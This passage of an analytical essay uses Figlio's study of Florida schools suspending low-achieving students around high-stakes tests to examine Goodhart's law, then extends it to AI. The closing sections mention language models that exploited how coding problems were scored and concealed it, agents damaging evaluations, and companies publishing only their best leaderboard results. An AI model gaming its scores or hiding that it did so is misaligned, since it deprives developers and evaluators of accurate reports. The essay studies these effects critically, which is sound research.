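This evidence still doesn't prove that the 157 schools did anything wrong. In a class of 30, the weakest tenth is three students, so one child with a cold can lower the group's attendance by 33 percentage points. Grouping schools by such noisy figures would flag some schools by chance. Bennett and colleagues do not report how many schools the same method would flag on an ordinary day, which would help show how common these mistakes are. The method might also miss the behavior Figlio described. If a school suspends a student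 a week before the test, the student is already absent when the prediction is made, so the absence on test day looks less surprising.

### Effects later in life

Figlio speculated that high-stakes testing might lead to more crime. There is good reason to worry about this for students who receive longer suspensions, because Darling-Hammond and colleagues cite causal evidence that suspensions harm academic performance and lead to more incarceration in both adolescence and adulthood. But accountability also affects students who aren't suspended, and Figlio later worked on a study that found less crime among students at schools under accountability pressure.

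The study, by Ozkan Eren, Figlio, Naci Mocan and Orgul Ozturk, appeared in the *Journal of Human Resources* in November 2025. It followed over 54,000 people who had started high school in South Carolina from 2000 to 2005, until they were in their early thirties. Students whose high school had received the state's lowest rating were nearly 3 percentage points (about 12 percent) less likely to be arrested as adults, according to Danelski's *School accountability yields long-term gains for students*, an article from the University of California, Riverside. Incarceration also fell, but that estimate was less precise.

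The researchers compared schools just below and just above the cutoff for the lowest rating, a method called regression discontinuity. Comparing all the lowest-rated schools with all the others would be misleading, because their students differ in many ways. According to an early draft, Eren, Figlio and colleagues (2023), *School Accountability, Long-Run Criminal Activity, and Self-Sufficiency*, the state scored each high school from 1 to 5, using exit exam results, eligibility for merit scholarships and, from 2002-03, graduation rates. In the first years, a school with 2.1 points was "unsatisfactory" and a school with 2.2 was "below average". Schools with such close scores should be much alike, so the rating is a plausible cause of later differences in their students' lives.

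Schools on both sides of the cutoff had to write improvement plans and could get help from the state. The "unsatisfactory" schools were under more pressure because the state could replace their leaders or take them over if they did not improve. The comparison therefore measures the effect of extra pressure within an accountability system, not the effect of having such a system.

The benefit seems to have come from changes inside the schools. Students were happier with the school environment, according to City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, and more of them passed the tenth-grade exit exam. Spending, teacher turnover and changes of principal did not rise significantly. In the draft, Eren and colleagues also found no meaningful change in suspension rates and no sign that schools were moving weak students into special education. The suspension result is reassuring,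 but it can't rule out longer suspensions near a test, and neither can the daily rates in the 2023 study.

The size of the effect on arrests is less certain than its direction. The draft used fewer years of students and mainly combined two cutoffs, and it found a reduction of 1.8 percentage points, or 8 percent. At the lowest cutoff alone, its estimate was 6.6 points, more than twice the published figure. Few schools were close to that cutoff, and one check in the draft relied on only 14 of them. The draft also reported less use of welfare programs, though the effect was clear only among women, while the published study found no significant effect.

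The finding applies only to schools at the bottom of the ratings. In the draft, Eren and colleagues found no significant effect on arrests or welfare for schools at the top of the ratings, although the schools they compared there were less well matched. Eren told Danelski that he was unsure whether the result supported a general policy. The result also does not rule out Figlio's worry about crime, because most students at a school could benefit while a few who receive long suspensions are worse off.

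Across the United States, accountability appears to have had modest benefits. Mansfield and Slichter (2026) estimate that a typical accountability system with high-stakes tests in seven grades increased students' schooling by 0.1 years, the equivalent of one extra year for one student in ten. Most of their estimated effects on work and income were not statistically significant.

According to Eren and colleagues' summary, a 2016 paper by David Deming and co-authors found that pressure from Texas's accountability system of the 1990s helped some students and harmed others. In schools at risk of a low rating, students became more likely to attend and finish a four-year college, and they earned more at age 25. In schools close to a high rating, low-achieving students got less education after high school and earned less.

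Deming and co-authors attribute the difference to how many weak students each kind of school had. A school close to a high rating usually had few, so it could raise its pass rate by moving them into special education, which exempted them from the test. Those students then took less demanding courses. A school at risk of a low rating had too many weak students to exempt, so it had more reason to teach them. This might also explain the stronger response in Florida's most affluent schools, if that difference was real.

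## What does the case show about optimizing a proxy?

Figlio's study would make a good example of Goodhart's law, but writers on the law don't seem to use it. None of the works RePEc lists as citing the working paper has a title about Goodhart's law, Campbell's law or AI, though RePEc mostly covers economics and could miss some. Even *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025), a long handbook chapter, cites several of Figlio's other papers but not this one.

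Writers on proxies and AI usually use school examples other than suspensions. Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, gives "teaching to the test" as the way test scores fail as a proxy, and Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, compare it to the gaming of AI benchmarks. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, use the American scandals in which teachers and principals altered students' scores.

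Figlio described a form of gaming that changes which students are tested. If a school suspends a weak student who then misses the test, its average rises even if every remaining score is accurate. Teaching to the test, by contrast, changes what students learn, so their scores rise by more than their general knowledge does, and altering answers changes the recorded scores.

The difference affects both how bad the gaming is and how to stop it. Teaching to the test at least involves some teaching, while students learn nothing from being absent. *Assessments in Education* (2022) cites the economist Edward Lazear's argument that incentives which lead to teaching to the test can sometimes still be the most efficient choice. A broader and less predictable test would make narrow drilling less useful, but a school would gain just as much as before from a weak student staying home.

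### Accuracy, distortion and harm

People who cite Goodhart's or Campbell's law may mean that a measure becomes less accurate, that it distorts the activity being measured, or that pursuing it makes the real goal worse. These claims need different evidence, and Figlio's study is most useful as evidence of distortion. Discipline is part of what schools do, and low achievers were punished more than other students for the same incident, by a margin that grew when and where the scores counted. The estimate is only just statistically significant, but it measures the distortion directly.

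The evidence that the measure became less accurate is weaker. If suspensions kept some weak students from taking the test, the pass rate overstated how well the school's students were doing. But Figlio's estimate of missed tests is very imprecise, and absences alone could have raised most schools' pass rates by only a fraction of a percentage point. For a school far from a grade cutoff, the rating would have been about as informative as before.

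The study can't show that pursuing test results reduced learning, because its only measure of what students learned in those years was the FCAT. Students given longer suspensions lost class time, but later studies of accountability found modest benefits for students overall.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a more exact idea of what a harmful proxy would look like. It treats a measure *M* as the goal *G* plus an error:

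*M = G + ξ*

If the errors follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, schools with higher results still tend to be better, but by less than the results suggest. If very large errors are common enough (technically, if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), a higher *M* can go with a lower *G* among the highest values of *M*. The paper calls this the strong form of Goodhart's law.

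To find the strong form in Florida, a researcher would have to show, using a separate measure of learning, that among the schools with the best FCAT results, students learned less at those with higher results. Suspensions alone are unlikely to have caused this, because the participation rules limited how much a school could gain from absences, and therefore the size of the error.

### Which kind of Goodhart effect is this?

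Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can stop tracking a goal. The basketball example in the table comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the others are Manheim and Garrabrant's own.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error | Choosing basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | At extreme values, the usual relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
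| Causal | The regulator's own action breaks the relationship | Someone builds so many windmills that they change the wind |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals breaks the relationship | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

Florida is best described as an adversarial case, because Figlio's evidence is about schools changing how they punished students. Regressional and extremal effects can occur even when nobody changes their behavior and a regulator just picks the highest scorers.

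Causal Goodhart is a closer alternative, since a suspension can change the pass rate without changing what anyone knows. But Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a teacher who changes test scores, and they call this causal only if the teacher is also the regulator. If the teacher is responding to someone else's metric, they call it adversarial. The Florida case is adversarial by this distinction, because the state set the ratings and the schools responded to them.

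The Florida case resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect. A regulator offers an incentive, and the agent raises the metric by changing something that the regulator had ignored or assumed was constant. In Florida this was the mix of students who took the test. The match is imperfect because the state had thought about absences and set minimum participation rates, though it had paid less attention to which students were absent. The match is also weaker if principals mainly wanted a quiet exam room, because then they were not trying to raise the metric.

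Manheim and Garrabrant use the name "Campbell's law" for a different adversarial case, where agents exploit a metric without the regulator giving them an incentive. The Florida study is evidence for Campbell's own claim, but it doesn't fit that category.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

An article from the American teachers' union AFT explains Campbell's law using the economist Herbert Simon's point that a number often captures only one aspect of what people want, so too much attention to it distorts the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a similar idea mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth explains their model and disputes part of what they concluded from it.

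The model describes the world as a list of *n* features, such as the amount of happiness or beauty. Each feature has a lowest possible value. True utility (how good things really are) depends on all *n* features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point one feature can increase only if another decreases.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that when a proxy is raised to its maximum, every feature it omits ends up at its lowest value. If an omitted feature were still above its lowest value, reducing it would free resources without affecting the proxy. Those resources could increase a feature that the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy, so it could not have been at its maximum.

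Neth illustrates this with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True utility is *x + y*, neither feature can go below zero, and the resource limit is:

*2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20*

The best outcome is *x = y ≈ 3.32*, for a total of about 6.64. If someone maximizes happiness alone, beauty falls to zero and happiness rises to about 4.25, which is then the total. This is a loss from (3, 3), where the total was 6, but a small gain from (2, 2), where it was 4.

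The small gain illustrates Neth's main objection to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who argued that, under a condition called compactness, maximizing a proxy eventually makes true utility fall. Neth points out that their result guarantees this only if the features the proxy omits can fall far enough. In the example, those features can't fall below zero, which limits the loss. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower limit, even though a proxy could clearly do harm when utility has such a limit.

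Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. Suppose some omitted feature is above its lowest value today, and every possible outcome with that feature at its lowest value would be worse than today. Then maximizing the proxy must eventually make things worse than they are today. This seems a better way to identify harmful proxies, because it depends on how much the omitted features matter and how the world is now.

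### Fair discipline as an omitted feature

In Florida the pass rate was the proxy, and fair discipline was one of the things it left out. A school's grade did not depend on whether two students received the same punishment for the same incident. According to the model, a school that cared only about its grade would have abandoned fairness wherever doing so raised the grade, and suspended as many students who were likely to fail as it could get away with.

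Neth's condition plausibly holds here, since few people would accept completely arbitrary punishment in return for a few points on the pass rate. But the condition only concerns where unlimited optimization would end, and Neth stresses that the result gives no information about how quickly this would happen. An average difference of 0.6 days is far from completely arbitrary punishment. So the model helps explain the direction of the pressure on Florida's schools, but it can't show that they became worse overall.

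The participation rules worked somewhat like the lower limits in Neth's example, because they limited how far schools could raise their results through absences. But they only capped the number of absent students and did not prevent unfairness in which students were absent. In the earlier example of a school where 65 of 100 students would pass, the pass rate is 65/95, or 68.4 percent, if five students who would fail are absent. If three of the five absent students would have passed, the rate is 62/95, or 65.3 percent. Participation is 95 percent in both cases, so the school can gain about three percentage points just by changing who is absent.

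There are signs that schools became more lenient with higher achievers as well as harsher with low achievers, as one would expect if they wanted strong students present and weak students absent without changing total attendance much. This fits the incentive from the participation rules, but the rules may not be the reason, because a strong student's presence raises the pass rate even without them.

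Learning fits Braganza's model less neatly than fairness does, because a school can raise its pass rate by teaching weak students, which also serves the goal. The model allows for this by representing the proxy and the goal as two directions with an angle between them. Someone who cares only about the proxy still does some good if the angle is less than 90 degrees, but does harm if it is more. The angle between test scores and learning is probably smaller when teaching is the easiest way to raise scores, and larger when schools can easily exclude students.

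### Can the argument extend to AI?

In each case, an optimizer finds a way to score well that the designer did not intend. Thomas and Uminsky describe a reimplementation of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in which the computer player learned to pass forever if the rules allowed it. Neth cites research from 2025 in which language models exploited the way coding and other problems were scored and concealed this.

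Some earlier AI research left out the kind of gaming that Florida illustrates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when developers optimize a language model against a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. They did not expect to observe adversarial Goodhart, in which a model manipulates the scoring on purpose, because their models were too weak to do it. They warned that their results might no longer hold once models could.

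We already have direct evidence of AI systems gaming their scores, so the Florida study is useful here for showing how the harm can fall on something the designers were not thinking about. The state was rating reading and math, and the harm appeared in school discipline. Neth suggests optimizing a proxy only until things start to get worse, but someone has to notice when they do, and this kind of harm is easy to miss. In Florida, noticing it required an economist with matched suspension and test records, and the working paper came out three years after the state had changed its incentives.

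The size of the effect in Florida is a poor guide to how far an AI system would pursue a proxy. Most of the principals and teachers at the 504 schools presumably cared about treating students fairly. In Braganza's model, a desire to do one's job well limits how far people pursue a proxy, which may partly explain the small effect. Developers often train an AI system with far more optimization pressure, and it may have no comparable motive to hold back. But it could also be supervised much more closely than a principal deciding on a suspension. The study provides no way to weigh these differences.

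Another reply is that Florida's rule was just badly designed, and that the lesson is to design better ones. Koretz (2017), in *Moving Beyond the Failure of Test-Based Accountability*, is skeptical of such promises. Koretz writes that whenever evidence against test-based accountability appeared, its supporters claimed that better tests would solve the problem, but better tests didn't solve it. Koretz thinks the main problem was how policymakers used the tests.

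This answer works well for teaching to the test but less well for suspensions, because counting absent students as low scorers would have removed the incentive to suspend weak students during testing. But Florida knew that schools might exploit absences, and its participation rules still left them some room to do so. Better design can therefore fix specific problems, but designers may miss some even when they know where to look.

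*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) suggests that better design may eventually stop working. It distinguishes agents that shift their effort toward what an evaluation covers from agents that damage the evaluation itself, and conjectures that a capable enough agent could do this damage faster than anyone could repair it. Keeping students from a test is a mild form of such damage, since it removes some of the data. But Florida's schools could not change the test or the grading formula, so Figlio's study is little help in judging the conjecture.

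### Choosing which AI scores to publish

AI companies can also influence which results count. The 2025 paper *The Leaderboard Illusion* described companies privately testing several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a chatbot ranking, and publishing only the best result. In May 2026, Haupt and colleagues still listed selective disclosure among the practices that systematically distort published rankings.

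Publishing only the best scores resembles the Florida case because each published score can be real while the selection is misleading. But a school has to guess which students will fail before they take the test, whereas a company can see the scores before choosing which to publish. The company can therefore also select for luck, deliberately causing regressional Goodhart. If it tests ten equally good versions and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score will on average be too high by about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the error.

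Haupt and colleagues propose a way to make benchmarks better incentives, by giving test items different weights instead of simply averaging them. In the simplest version of their model, the best weight for an item is:

*v = xw / (x + rs)*

Here *w* is the item's value to society, *x* is how easily a company can improve its performance on the item, *s* is how noisy the results are, and *r* is how much the company dislikes risk. An item should get less weight if its results are noisy or hard to improve. For example, if *x* = 1 and *rs* = 1, the weight is half of *w*.

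Better weights would not prevent selective disclosure, because in this model companies can raise their expected score only by improving their AI, not by testing many versions and hiding the worse ones. A leaderboard could address selective disclosure more directly by publishing the result of every version a company submits, much as a state could count every absent student. This would remove the advantage of repeated testing on the leaderboard itself, but companies could still run similar tests privately and submit only the best version.
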